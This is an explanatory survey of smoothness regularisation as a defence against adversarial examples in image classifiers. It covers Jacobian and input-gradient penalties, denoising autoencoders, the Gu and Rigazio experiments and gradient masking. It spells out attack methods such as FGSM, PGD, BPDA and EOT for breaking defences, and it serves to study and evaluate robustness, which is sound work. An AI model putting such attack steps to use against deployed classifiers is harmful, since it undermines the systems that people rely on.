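# Smoothness regularisation against adversarial examples, and whether it protects away from the training data

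## Adversarial examples, local smoothness and the data manifold

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, recognised correctly, and altered them until AlexNet labelled each one an ostrich. People could barely tell the altered photographs from the originals.

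Smoothness regularisation is a family of defences meant to make a network's output change little when its input changes little, at least near the training data. Some add a penalty on the network's derivatives to the training objective. Others run each input through a denoiser (a network that turns a noisy input back into a clean one) or average the classifier's outputs over many noisy copies of the input. All depend on the training data to define a normal input, and it is much less clear how far their protection extends beyond that data.

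### Budget and robust accuracy

Testing a defence requires a precise limit on the attacker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the usual limit, under which a changed version x′ of a natural input x is an adversarial example if the model misclassifies x′ and the distance between x and x′ is at most some small number ε. The difference δ = x′ − x is the perturbation, and ε is the perturbation budget.

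A budget must specify the norm used to measure it. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, and the l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the most common budget is 8/255 in l-infinity, which is eight of the 255 brightness steps. Each picture has 3,072 values, so changing all of them by that amount gives an l2 length of about 1.74. Carlini and colleagues concede that limits of this kind match real attackers poorly, but argue that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

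Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Checking every perturbation in 3,072 dimensions is impossible, so researchers run strong attacks and count the inputs on which the attacks fail, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) explain in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. This gives an upper bound, since a better attack might cause errors on more inputs. In their experiments, a standard network classified 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images correctly but had a robust accuracy of 0%.

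A model is locally smooth if its output changes little within a small ball around a data point. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that people had taken this property for granted, and that tests with random noise seem to confirm it. They added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to handwritten digits from MNIST, whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. The digits became hardly readable, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Perturbations chosen to cause errors, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, brought accuracy to zero.

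### Why small derivatives mean small changes

Let L(x, y) be the loss, the number that training pushes down, which is large when the model gives the correct label y a low probability. The input gradient ∇ₓL is the derivative of the loss with respect to each value of the input, with the network's weights held fixed. For a small perturbation, the first-order Taylor expansion gives

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + ∇ₓL(x, y) · δ.

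If an attacker can change the input by at most ε in l2 norm, the best step is along the gradient, which raises the loss by about ε‖∇ₓL‖₂. If the limit is on the l-infinity norm instead, the best step moves each input value by ε in the direction given by the sign of its derivative. This raises the loss by about ε‖∇ₓL‖₁, which is ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this step as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM).

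High dimension helps the attacker because small changes to many inputs add up. If a linear model has n inputs and its weights have average magnitude m, the step changes the model's score by εmn, which grows with n even though no single input changes by more than ε. Random noise doesn't have this effect because its contributions to the score cancel on average. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the method on a logistic regression model that classified 3s and 7s with a 1.6% error rate. At ε = 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%.

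A classifier has several outputs, one per class, and the Jacobian J collects all their derivatives: the entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input value j. Its Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squares of all entries. To first order the outputs move by Jδ, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, applied row by row, gives

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖₂ ≈ ‖Jδ‖₂ ≤ ‖J‖_F ‖δ‖₂.

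If ‖J‖_F is 0.5 and the l2 budget is 0.1, the output vector moves by at most about 0.05, and the gap between any two classes shrinks by at most about 0.07. A class that leads by more than that keeps its lead. A contractive penalty uses this bound by adding a multiple of ‖J‖_F², averaged over the training points, to the loss.

The bound relies on an expansion that ignores curvature, and a function can be flat at every training point but steep in between. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined piecewise-linear networks and found that moving in the FGSM direction crossed significantly more linear pieces than moving in a random direction, so the slope changed more often in the direction of the attack. A small derivative at x therefore limits the change in some neighbourhood of x, but the derivative alone does not determine the size of that neighbourhood.

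### How researchers attack a defence

Since one linear step can miss, the standard attack takes many. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used projected gradient descent (PGD), which for an l-infinity budget repeats

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) ).

Here α is a step size and Π projects the result back into the ball of radius ε around the original input. The attack often starts from a random point in the ball. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times around single test images and found that the losses it reached clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. They also used PGD for adversarial training, which repeatedly generates adversarial examples against the current network and updates the weights to classify them correctly.

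PGD can still fail for trivial reasons. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed the fixed step size and the usual cross-entropy loss. If a network gives the correct class a probability that the computer rounds to 1, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to move in. For a CIFAR-10 model with this fault, they found that dividing its raw scores by a constant made PGD's estimate of its robustness much more accurate without changing any of its decisions. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports that gradients also round to zero in small networks for voting data.

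Croce and Hein's remedy was AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's scores. The third, FAB, also has full access to the model, while the fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients. On more than 50 models from 35 papers, AutoAttack found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimal test for new defences and did not claim it was the strongest possible. It remains the standard tool of the public leaderboard RobustBench, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026).

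PGD's failure in these cases is an example of gradient masking, in which a defence makes gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Smoothness penalties carry a particular risk of this because they train the network to have small gradients. A network can shrink the loss gradient at its training points by becoming extremely confident there, without moving its decision boundary.

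Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, listed checks for evaluating a defence. An iterative attack should succeed more often than a single-step one, and an attack with full knowledge of the network should succeed more often than one without. Random search should not find adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks fail. Allowing larger perturbations should raise the attack's success rate, and with no limit on their size the attack should always succeed. A defence that fails any of these checks has probably made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

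### Why the attack must include the preprocessing

Many defences put a preprocessing step g, such as a denoiser, in front of a classifier f, so the full system computes f(g(x)). If an attack targets f alone, g may well remove the perturbation, which makes the defence look excellent. An attacker who knows about g will instead search for an x′ that makes f(g(x′)) wrong. If g is differentiable, existing techniques suffice, because the chain rule gives the Jacobian of the whole system as J_f, evaluated at g(x), times J_g, evaluated at x. The 2014 work that put a denoiser in front of a classifier immediately ran into this problem.

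Carlini and colleagues argue that a defence should not depend on keeping g secret. They cite Kerckhoffs' principle, the rule in cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a replaceable key is public. A defence may draw fresh random numbers for each input, but it should be tested against an attacker who knows their distribution.

Some preprocessing steps have no usable derivative. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, and a rounding function is flat almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues addressed this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real preprocessor g on the forward pass and replaces it with a differentiable approximation on the backward pass. Since a good preprocessor returns something close to its input, g(x) ≈ x, the identity function is often a good enough approximation, and the attacker then only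 has to compute the gradient of the classifier f at the point g(x). Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors matter little over many iterations.

To attack a defence that applies a random transformation t to the input, the attacker uses expectation over transformation (EOT). The gradient for one draw of t is a poor guide to the next draw, so at each step the attacker averages the gradients over a sample of draws. This average estimates the expected gradient, which equals the gradient of the expected output.

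Athalye and colleagues tried these techniques on nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the attacks broke six of those completely and one partly. One defence resized and padded each image at random. Its inventors had said that a stronger attack, covering more of the random choices, was computationally impossible. Under their own strongest attack it kept 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but EOT reduced this to 0%. Another defence dropped pixels at random and reconstructed the image. EOT and BPDA together reduced its accuracy from over 60% to 0%.

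Gradient masking still occurs. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested image-compression models as preprocessing. One held up well against attacks that used its own gradients, but its robust accuracy collapsed when the attack replaced the backward pass with an approximation.

### The data manifold

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, but a random list of that length almost never looks like a photograph. Natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and researchers commonly assume that they lie near a smooth surface of much lower dimension, called the data manifold. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the manifold for one class of CIFAR-10 images has roughly 20 dimensions.

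At a point x on the manifold, the directions that stay on the surface to first order form the tangent space, and the directions at right angles to it are normal. Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, write the split with a projection matrix Pₓ:

δ = Pₓδ + (I − Pₓ)δ.

The first term is the tangent part of the step and the second is the normal part, which is zero for an on-manifold step and nonzero for an off-manifold step. The input gradient splits in the same way, and because the two parts are perpendicular, its squared length is the sum of theirs. A penalty on the gradient therefore applies to both parts. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the normal part is easier to reduce, because the classifier needs some slope along the manifold to tell the classes apart, whereas slope perpendicular to it does not improve accuracy on the data.

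With about 20 tangent directions out of 3,072, a random step has on average less than 1% of its squared length along the manifold, so nearly every random change to an image moves it off the manifold. Adversarial perturbations are not random, so it takes separate evidence to show that they work through their component normal to the manifold.

The phrase "away from the training data" covers three situations that call for different things from a classifier.

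- **A small off-manifold step.** The input sits just beside a training or test point, and a person sees the same object as before. The right answer is the label of the original, and a smooth classifier gives it.
- **An input far from the data.** A noise image resembles no training example and belongs to no class. Salvatore and colleagues produced images that a network put in a class with more than 90% confidence, starting from random noise and following the gradient. The best response would be to decline to answer, which an ordinary classifier cannot do.
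- **A legitimate input of a kind that training rarely showed.** Szegedy and colleagues mention the same object from another viewpoint, which can be a long way off in pixel space. Such an input has a correct label, and it may lie on the manifold of natural images, in a stretch where the training set has few points or none.

Smoothness in a small ball around a data point directly constrains the classifier only for small steps away from that point. Srinivas and colleagues note that even the ideal classifier, which knows exactly how each class generates its data, has no defined output off the manifold, because every class has probability zero there. Close to the manifold, we can still assign a class by the convention that a tiny change does not alter it, but this convention does not apply farther out.

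### An example in two dimensions

Suppose that every data point lies on the line x₂ = 0 and belongs to the positive class if x₁ > 0 and to the negative class if x₁ < 0. This line is the data manifold, with x₁ as the tangent direction and x₂ as the normal direction. A classifier that predicts the sign of x₁ + a·x₂ labels every data point correctly for any value of a, because the second term is zero on the line.

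The gradient of the score is (1, a), with length √(1 + a²), and the distance from the point (1, 0) to the decision boundary is 1/√(1 + a²).

| a | Length of gradient | Distance from (1, 0) to the boundary | Score at (5, 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10.05 | 0.0995 | 1,005 |
| −10 | 10.05 | 0.0995 | −995 |

For a = 10 the nearest boundary point is about (0.990, −0.099). The attacker's step is almost perpendicular to the data, and an attacker restricted to the line would need a step of length 1, about ten times as long. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (Tanay and Griffin, 2016) gives a general account of adversarial examples based on boundaries that tilt towards the data in this way.

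Ordinary training does not correct the tilt. If the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so that a = w₂/w₁, the derivative of the loss with respect to w₂ is proportional to x₂. Since x₂ is zero for every training point, w₂ keeps its initial value. Adding a penalty λ(w₁² + w₂²), which for a linear model also penalises the squared length of the score's input gradient, shrinks w₂ to zero without reducing accuracy, because w₂ does not affect the loss on the training data. The boundary becomes vertical and its distance from (1, 0) rises to 1, the best any straight boundary can do while fitting data on both sides of zero.

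The penalised classifier gives the point (5, 100) a score of 5, the same as (5, 0), and labels it positive. This label depends on the penalty's preference for small weights, because every training point has x₂ = 0. If (5, 100) is noise, it has no correct label. If it is a real but rare case, the correct label could be positive, or it could be negative because the classes swap above x₂ = 50. The training set, the penalty and the fitted classifier would be the same either way.

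## The denoising autoencoder and the Deep Contractive Network of 2014

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tried two ways of making a classifier locally smooth. They first cleaned the images with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, before passing them to an existing classifier. After an attack on the combined system succeeded, they trained the classifier itself with a penalty on its derivatives and called the result a Deep Contractive Network. All the experiments used MNIST digits, which are 28 × 28 pixels, and networks that are tiny by current standards.

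### The attack and its measure of distortion

Gu and Rigazio took their attack from Szegedy and colleagues. Given an image x and a wrong label l, it searches for the perturbation r that minimises

c‖r‖₂ + L(x + r, l),

subject to every pixel of x + r staying between 0 and 1. The first term favours short perturbations, and the second favours perturbations that make the network answer l. The constant c sets the balance between them. The original procedure searched for a suitable c for every image. To save time, Gu and Rigazio used one value per network, choosing the one that gave the shortest perturbations while still causing errors on more than 99% of the images.

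This attack has no perturbation budget and is designed to succeed on nearly every image, so Gu and Rigazio measured robustness by the average perturbation size. This average is only an upper bound on the average size an attacker needs, because a value of c that works for the hardest images makes the perturbations of easier images larger than necessary.

They define distortion as (1/n) Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)², the mean squared change per pixel, but the numbers they report seem to be the square root of this. Their smallest network has a distortion of 0.084. If that is a mean square, the l2 length of the perturbation is √(784 × 0.084), or about 8.1. MNIST pixels have a mean of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.31, so a typical image has an l2 length of about 9.4, and erasing the digit would give a mean squared change of about 0.11. The supposedly small perturbations would then be almost as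 large as the change needed to erase the digit. If 0.084 is a root mean square, the length is 0.084 × √784 = 0.084 × 28, or about 2.4. This reading also fits the standard deviation of about 0.06 that Szegedy and colleagues needed on the same kind of image. The l2 lengths below assume it.

### An autoencoder in front of the classifier

Gu and Rigazio initially assumed that adversarial examples sit in small pockets of input space, so that a small random change would move an image out. They added Gaussian noise to the input and hidden layers of a convolutional network and averaged its predictions over 20 runs. With a standard deviation of 0.1, this recovered a little over 35% of the adversarial examples. Blurring the images with a kernel of size 5 cut the same network's error on adversarial examples from 100% to 53.8%, but raised its error on clean images from 0.9% to 1.2%. With a kernel of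 size 11, the error was 43.8% on adversarial examples and 4.0% on clean images. Gu and Rigazio concluded that the pockets are fairly large and that the perturbations consist mostly of fine detail, which blurring removes.

Gu and Rigazio got far better results with autoencoders that had three hidden layers, of 256, 128 and 256 units. They trained each one to turn adversarial versions of the training images back into the originals while leaving clean images unchanged. The error fell from about 100% to between 2.2% and 2.7% on new adversarial images made against the same classifier as those used in training, and to at most 9.2% on images made against other classifiers.

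These tests used perturbations computed against the classifier alone. Gu and Rigazio then treated the autoencoder and the classifier as a single network and ran the attack on that. The attack succeeded again, with smaller perturbations than before.

| Classifier | Error on the old adversarial images, with autoencoder | Distortion needed against the classifier alone | Distortion needed against both together |
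|---|---|---|---|
| N100-100-10 | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| N200-200-10 | 2.2% | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| AE400-10 | 2.7% | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| ConvNet | 2.6% | 0.095 | 0.038 |

The first two classifiers have two hidden layers of 100 or 200 units each, the third builds on an autoencoder, and the fourth is the convolutional network. The defence had seemed to correct almost every error, but with it in place the l2 length of the average perturbation for the convolutional network fell from about 2.7 to about 1.1, so a successful attack on the system needed a change less than half as large.

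### Why the combined network was more fragile

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the combined network is J_f(g(x)) · J_g(x), where g is now the autoencoder and f the classifier. An attacker looks for a small step δ that J_g turns into a change to which f is sensitive. The autoencoder had learned to cancel the perturbations in its training set, so J_g shrinks steps in those directions. Its training did not limit what J_g does to steps in other directions. If J_g stretches one of these into a change to which f is sensitive, the attacker needs a smaller step than before.

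Adding a third coordinate to the earlier two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Let x₂ and x₃ be zero for all data, and let the classifier's score be x₁ + 10x₂. An attacker who starts at (1, 0, 0) mostly changes x₂ and needs a step of about 0.0995. A preprocessor g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (x₁, 2.5x₃, 0) placed in front of the classifier returns clean data unchanged and deletes any change to x₂, so it repairs all the old adversarial examples. But the combined system's score is x₁ + 25x₃, which puts the nearest boundary point only 1/√626 ≈ 0.040 away. Training on the clean data and the old adversarial examples would never expose this fault, because x₃ is zero in both.

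The ConvNet's distortion fell by a factor of 2.5, the same as in this example, but Gu and Rigazio did not measure J_g. The autoencoder may also have moved some clean images closer to a decision boundary. Gu and Rigazio themselves attributed the fall to the autoencoder having learned without any knowledge of the classification task, which left it with more "blind-spots" with respect to that task. Its training loss counts errors in all pixels equally, but the classifier may react strongly to a pattern of errors that adds little to that loss. They concluded that a defence should train the whole system end to end and penalise changes in the final output.

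### What a denoising autoencoder learns

The first autoencoder was trained on adversarial examples. Gu and Rigazio also tried a standard denoising autoencoder, trained with independent Gaussian noise on every pixel. The four classifiers misclassified 4.9% to 11.5% of the old adversarial images when the noise level was 0.1, and 10.0% to 16.3% when it was 0.5. The denoising autoencoder removed most of the adversarial perturbations without being trained on any, but attacking the combined network again took less distortion than attacking the classifier alone.

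There is a precise account of what such a network learns. Let p be the probability density of the data and σ the standard deviation of the noise. As Alain and Bengio (2012), in *What Regularized Auto-Encoders Learn from the Data Generating Distribution*, proved, the reconstruction r(x) with the smallest expected squared error is

r(x) = E[p(x + ε)(x + ε)] / E[p(x + ε)],

where ε is Gaussian noise. This is an average of the points around x, weighted by how likely each is as a clean image. For small noise, p(x + ε) ≈ p(x) + ∇p(x) · ε. The numerator then becomes p(x)x + σ²∇p(x) and the denominator p(x), which gives

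r(x) ≈ x + σ² ∇log p(x).

The score, which is the gradient of the log density, points in the direction in which the density grows fastest. A good denoiser therefore moves x slightly towards more probable inputs. Later defences such as MagNet are also designed to move inputs back towards the data.

Suppose the data have a Gaussian spread around the manifold, with standard deviation s in some normal direction. The best denoiser multiplies any offset in that direction by s²/(s² + σ²). If s is 0.05 and σ is 0.1, it removes 80% of the offset. Along the manifold the density changes slowly, so the score is close to zero and the denoiser barely moves the input. The denoiser can therefore undo the off-manifold part of a perturbation, but not a step along the manifold to another plausible image.

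Near the data, the ideal denoiser does not stretch any direction the way the faulty preprocessor above did. Alain and Bengio show that, for small noise, its Jacobian is approximately the identity plus σ² times the matrix of second derivatives of log p, so the denoiser leaves steps along the manifold nearly unchanged and shrinks steps across it. Gu and Rigazio therefore thought the weakness of their denoising autoencoder probably came from imperfect training.

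Even the theory offers less away from the training data. Halfway between two dense regions, the reconstruction must switch from moving inputs towards one region to moving them towards the other, so nearby inputs move apart. At the switching point, the denoiser leaves the input unchanged although it is improbable, and *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, warns that a low reconstruction error does not imply a high probability. Where p(x) is zero, the best reconstruction is undefined for small noise, because no training example comes from there. Alain and Bengio trained denoising autoencoders on points along a spiral and found that the reconstructions pointed back to the curve from nearby. Farther out, one badly trained model had spurious points of attraction. They also noted that if the training noise is very small, the network has no examples away from the manifold from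 which to learn how to return to it.

### Noise training as a penalty on the Jacobian

Training with noise has a second interpretation, which led Gu and Rigazio to their other defence. Let f be any network with a squared-error loss and target y, and add Gaussian noise ε with variance σ² to each input value. To first order f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + Jε, so the expected loss is

E‖f(x + ε) − y‖² ≈ ‖f(x) − y‖² + 2(f(x) − y) · J E[ε] + E‖Jε‖².

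The middle term is zero because the noise has mean zero. The components of the noise are independent, so the last term is E[εᵀJᵀJε] = σ² tr(JᵀJ), which equals σ²‖J‖_F². This leaves

E‖f(x + ε) − y‖² ≈ ‖f(x) − y‖² + σ²‖J‖_F².

Training on noisy inputs therefore approximates training on clean inputs with a contractive penalty of strength σ².

The derivation omits one term of the same order. The second derivatives of f contribute σ² times the network's error times the trace of its Hessian, the matrix of those derivatives. Alain and Bengio could drop this term for a denoising autoencoder because its reconstruction error goes to zero along with the noise. Rifai, Glorot and colleagues (2011) pointed out in *Adding noise to the input of a model* that, for a network that still makes errors, the term can be negative and reward strong curvature. They credited the basic equivalence to Christopher Bishop's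 work of 1995 and compared the two methods on MNIST. The test error was 1.82% for an ordinary network, 1.33% with input noise, 1.31% with an explicit Jacobian penalty and 1.19% with both. These are errors on clean digits, since this work predates the discovery of adversarial examples.

Classifiers usually use a cross-entropy loss, and *Knowledge Transfer with Jacobian Matching* (2018) derives a similar formula for it. The penalty is the squared length of the input gradient of the correct class's probability, divided by the square of that probability. This equals the squared length of the input gradient of the loss, which later defences penalised directly.

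### The contractive penalty

The explicit penalty came from the contractive autoencoder of Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, which they designed to learn useful features from unlabelled data. An encoder turns the input x into a hidden representation h, and a decoder reconstructs x from h. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ‖∂h/∂x‖_F²

summed over the training set. The penalty pushes the representation to stay constant around each training point, while the reconstruction error rises if the encoder maps neighbouring images to the same representation. As a result the encoder keeps most of its sensitivity along the data manifold and loses it in the normal directions.

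When the hidden units use the sigmoid function, the penalty has a simple form:

‖∂h/∂x‖_F² = Σᵢ (hᵢ(1 − hᵢ))² Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ².

A network can reduce the contractive penalty by shrinking the weights W or by saturating the hidden units, driving their values close to 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is almost flat. Moving a unit from 0.5 to 0.01 cuts its contribution to the penalty by a factor of more than 600, even if its weights stay the same. In the MNIST experiments, 86% of the contractive autoencoder's units were saturated on average, compared with 18% for a denoising autoencoder trained with Gaussian noise. Classifiers built on the two had almost the same test error.

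Rifai and colleagues also measured how the contraction changed with distance from the data. They paired each validation point with a point chosen at random on a sphere around it, then divided the distance between their representations by the distance between the inputs. This ratio was small close to the data and grew with the sphere's radius, so the contraction weakened with distance. It strengthened again only at about the largest distance between two training examples, because of saturation. They regarded this local effect as the purpose of the penalty, since an encoder that contracted equally at all distances would only rescale the input.

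### From the whole network to single layers

Gu and Rigazio wanted to apply the same idea to a classifier with output y, which means penalising ‖∂y/∂x‖_F at every training point. They considered this too expensive to compute. Instead they penalised each layer separately, with h₀ = x and the last h equal to y:

loss + Σⱼ λⱼ ‖∂hⱼ/∂hⱼ₋₁‖_F.

They wrote the norms without the square that appears in the contractive autoencoder and in the noise derivation.

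The layer-wise penalty works because the Jacobian J of the whole network is the product of the Jacobians J₁, J₂, … of its layers, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms:

‖J‖_F ≤ ‖J₁‖_F · ‖J₂‖_F · … .

If the sum of the layer norms is small, this product must also be small, because the geometric mean of positive numbers never exceeds their average.

The bound can be far larger than the true norm. Suppose that the first layer doubles one direction and shrinks a second to a tenth, and that the next layer shrinks the first direction to a tenth and doubles the second. Each layer has a norm of about 2, so the bound is about 4. But the two layers together multiply both directions by 0.2, so the true norm is 0.28. The bound would be tight only if each layer's most amplified direction fed into the most amplified direction of the next. The Frobenius norm loosens the bound further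 because it grows with the number of directions. A layer that passes 100 values through unchanged has a norm of 10, so three such layers have a bound of 1,000 and a true norm of 10.

Research on Lipschitz constants faces the same problem. The Lipschitz constant of a network is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between any two inputs. *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks* (2023) notes that computing it exactly is NP-hard and uses the product of the layers' spectral norms as an upper bound. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. This bound is popular because it is easy to compute, but according to *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) it can be far too pessimistic, partly because it ignores that the slope of common activation functions always lies between 0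 and 1. *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* (2023) describes a construction that limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole network to 1 while allowing the norms of individual layers to exceed 1.

These Lipschitz bounds hold everywhere, including far from the data, but Gu and Rigazio's penalty uses the slopes of the activation functions at the training points, so it controls the network only around those points. Because the bound is loose, the penalty also penalises a layer's amplification even when the rest of the network would cancel it. Gu and Rigazio acknowledged that the layer-wise version limits the network's capacity and does not guarantee the best solution for the full penalty.

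### What the penalty achieved

Gu and Rigazio trained the four classifiers again with the penalty, until their accuracy almost matched that of the originals, and repeated the attack.

| Network | Clean error, original | Clean error, contractive | Distortion, original | Distortion, contractive | l2 length, original and contractive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N100-100-10 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 0.084 | 0.107 | 2.4 and 3.0 |
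| N200-200-10 | 1.6% | 2.0% | 0.087 | 0.102 | 2.4 and 2.9 |
| AE400-10 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.098 | 0.106 | 2.7 and 3.0 |
| ConvNet | 0.9% | 1.2% | 0.095 | 0.106 | 2.7 and 3.0 |

The attack still succeeded on 100% of the inputs. The perturbations grew by 27% for the smallest network and by 12% for the ConvNet, which also made a third more errors on clean images. Gu and Rigazio considered adversarial examples unavoidable in any feed-forward network and aimed only to make the smallest successful perturbation more noticeable. The penalty helped a little by that standard, whereas the autoencoder had made the result worse.

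Even this gain may be overstated, because gradient masking can make an attack find larger perturbations without moving the nearest adversarial example farther away. Gu and Rigazio did not try a second attack to rule this out, nor did they report robust accuracy at a fixed maximum perturbation size.

Training with noise raised the distortion almost as much as the contractive penalty did. On N200-200-10, Gaussian noise on the input raised it from 0.087 to 0.095, with a clean error of 1.8%. Noise on the input and all hidden layers raised it to 0.099 and the contractive penalty to 0.102, both with a clean error of 2.0%. Combining the penalty with input noise gave 0.108 and a clean error of 2.2%. The difference between 0.099 and 0.102 is about 3%, and no measure of spread is reported for these averages.

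The derivation above suggests that the results should be similar. *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections* (2020) extends the derivation to noise in every layer and finds that such noise also acts approximately as a penalty built from the network's Jacobian. Networks trained with the noise followed almost identical paths during training to those trained with the explicit penalty. Gu and Rigazio preferred the explicit penalty for efficiency, since noise training needs many passes over the data to have its full effect.

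### Later layer-wise penalties

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, objected that the layer-wise penalty takes a lot of computation for wide layers and tends to lower test accuracy. They noted that it encourages saturation indirectly, and proposed encouraging saturation directly by penalising each unit's distance from the flat part of its activation function, which takes less computation. On MNIST, their convolutional network correctly classified 98.45% of FGSM examples at ε = 0.25 without having trained on any, compared with 83.83% for an adversarially trained network. The saturated network also withstood iterative attacks.

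A month later, *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"* (2017) attributed this robustness to gradient masking. The attacks had failed because the derivatives of a saturated network are too small for a computer to represent reliably. Making the sigmoid functions slightly less steep while computing the gradient hardly changed the units' values, but it made the gradient usable, and the attacks then succeeded. A contractive penalty can also cause gradient masking in networks with sigmoid units, because saturating the units is one way to reduce the penalty.

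The layer-wise penalty returned in 2026 under another name. Martnishn (2026), in *DREG*, adds to the loss

λ · (1/L) Σₗ Σᵢ φ′(zᵢ)² ‖Wᵢ‖²,

where L is the number of layers, φ′(zᵢ) is the slope of the activation function at unit i of layer l, and Wᵢ is the row of weights leading into that unit. The Jacobian of a layer consists of its weight rows, each multiplied by the slope of its unit, so the inner sum is exactly the squared Frobenius norm of that Jacobian. DREG is therefore Gu and Rigazio's penalty with squared norms and equal weights on all layers. Martnishn does not cite their paper, but names the contractive autoencoder and several penalties on the Jacobian of a whole network as forerunners. If all the slopes were 1, it would reduce to weight decay, the standard penalty on the sum of squared weights.

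Martnishn compared DREG with four other regularisers and with no regularisation in 960 training runs on eight datasets of images, text, tables and heart signals. All the networks were small, with two or three hidden layers. DREG had the highest average accuracy, at 76.70%, against 76.55% for dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and 76.27% with no regularisation. Its leads over dropout and over spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can amplify its input, were not statistically significant.

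Martnishn tested robustness to noise on MNIST with 40% of the training labels corrupted, and on heart signals with heavy random noise. Spectral normalisation did slightly better than DREG on the noisy datasets, at 75.30% against 75.19%. Martnishn ran no adversarial attacks and cautions against extending the results to adversarial perturbations without further tests.

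## Penalising the input gradient, from small networks to ImageNet

Gu and Rigazio penalised each layer separately because they thought the derivatives of the whole network would take too much computation. Later researchers penalised the whole network, often through the input gradient of the loss. This method had a reputation as a weak substitute for adversarial training until Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, used it to come within five percentage points of adversarial training on ImageNet.

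### From an attack budget to a penalty

Write g for the input gradient ∇ₓL(x, y). The FGSM step raises the loss by about ε‖g‖₁. To first order, no other perturbation within the same l-infinity budget does better, because every such δ satisfies

g · δ ≤ Σᵢ |gᵢ| |δᵢ| ≤ ε Σᵢ |gᵢ| = ε‖g‖₁.

For any other norm, the worst increase is ε‖g‖*, where the dual norm ‖g‖* is the largest value of g · δ over all δ of norm 1. The l1 norm is the dual of the l-infinity norm, and the l2 norm is its own dual. A penalty against a particular attacker should use the dual of the norm that limits the attacker.

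Adding the worst increase to the loss gives

L(x, y) + ε‖g‖₁ ≈ L(x + ε · sign(g), y).

The right-hand side is the loss on an FGSM example, and one-step adversarial training minimises this loss. The two methods differ when the loss is curved, because adversarial training evaluates the loss at the shifted point, while the penalty extrapolates from the slope at x.

Many versions of the penalty square the norm. Finlay and Oberman (2019) derive this form in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness* by replacing the hard limit on δ with a term ‖δ‖²/(2τ), subtracted from the loss the attacker maximises. A larger τ penalises large perturbations less. To first order, a perturbation of size t raises this objective by at most t‖g‖* − t²/(2τ), which is largest at t = τ‖g‖*, where it equals (τ/2)‖g‖*².

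### Computing the penalty

Training needs the derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights, but the penalty itself contains a derivative with respect to the input. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun handled this in 1991 with double backpropagation, which they used to improve accuracy on new data. One backward pass computes the input gradient g and records every operation. A second pass goes back through that record to find how each weight affects the size of g.

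Finlay and Oberman considered double backpropagation too slow for large networks and used a finite difference instead. They compute g, scale it to a direction d = g/‖g‖₂ of length 1, and from then on treat d as a constant. The penalty is

((L(x + hd, y) − L(x, y)) / h)² ≈ ‖g‖₂²,

with h = 0.01 in their experiments. Since d is constant, ordinary backpropagation gives the derivative with respect to the weights. For l-infinity attacks they use d = sign(g)/√N, where N is the number of input values, so that the difference quotient approximates ‖g‖₁/√N. The shifted point is then a very small FGSM step away from x. Finite differences were about 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks for MNIST and about 50% faster on networks for CIFAR-10.

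### Loss gradients and Jacobians

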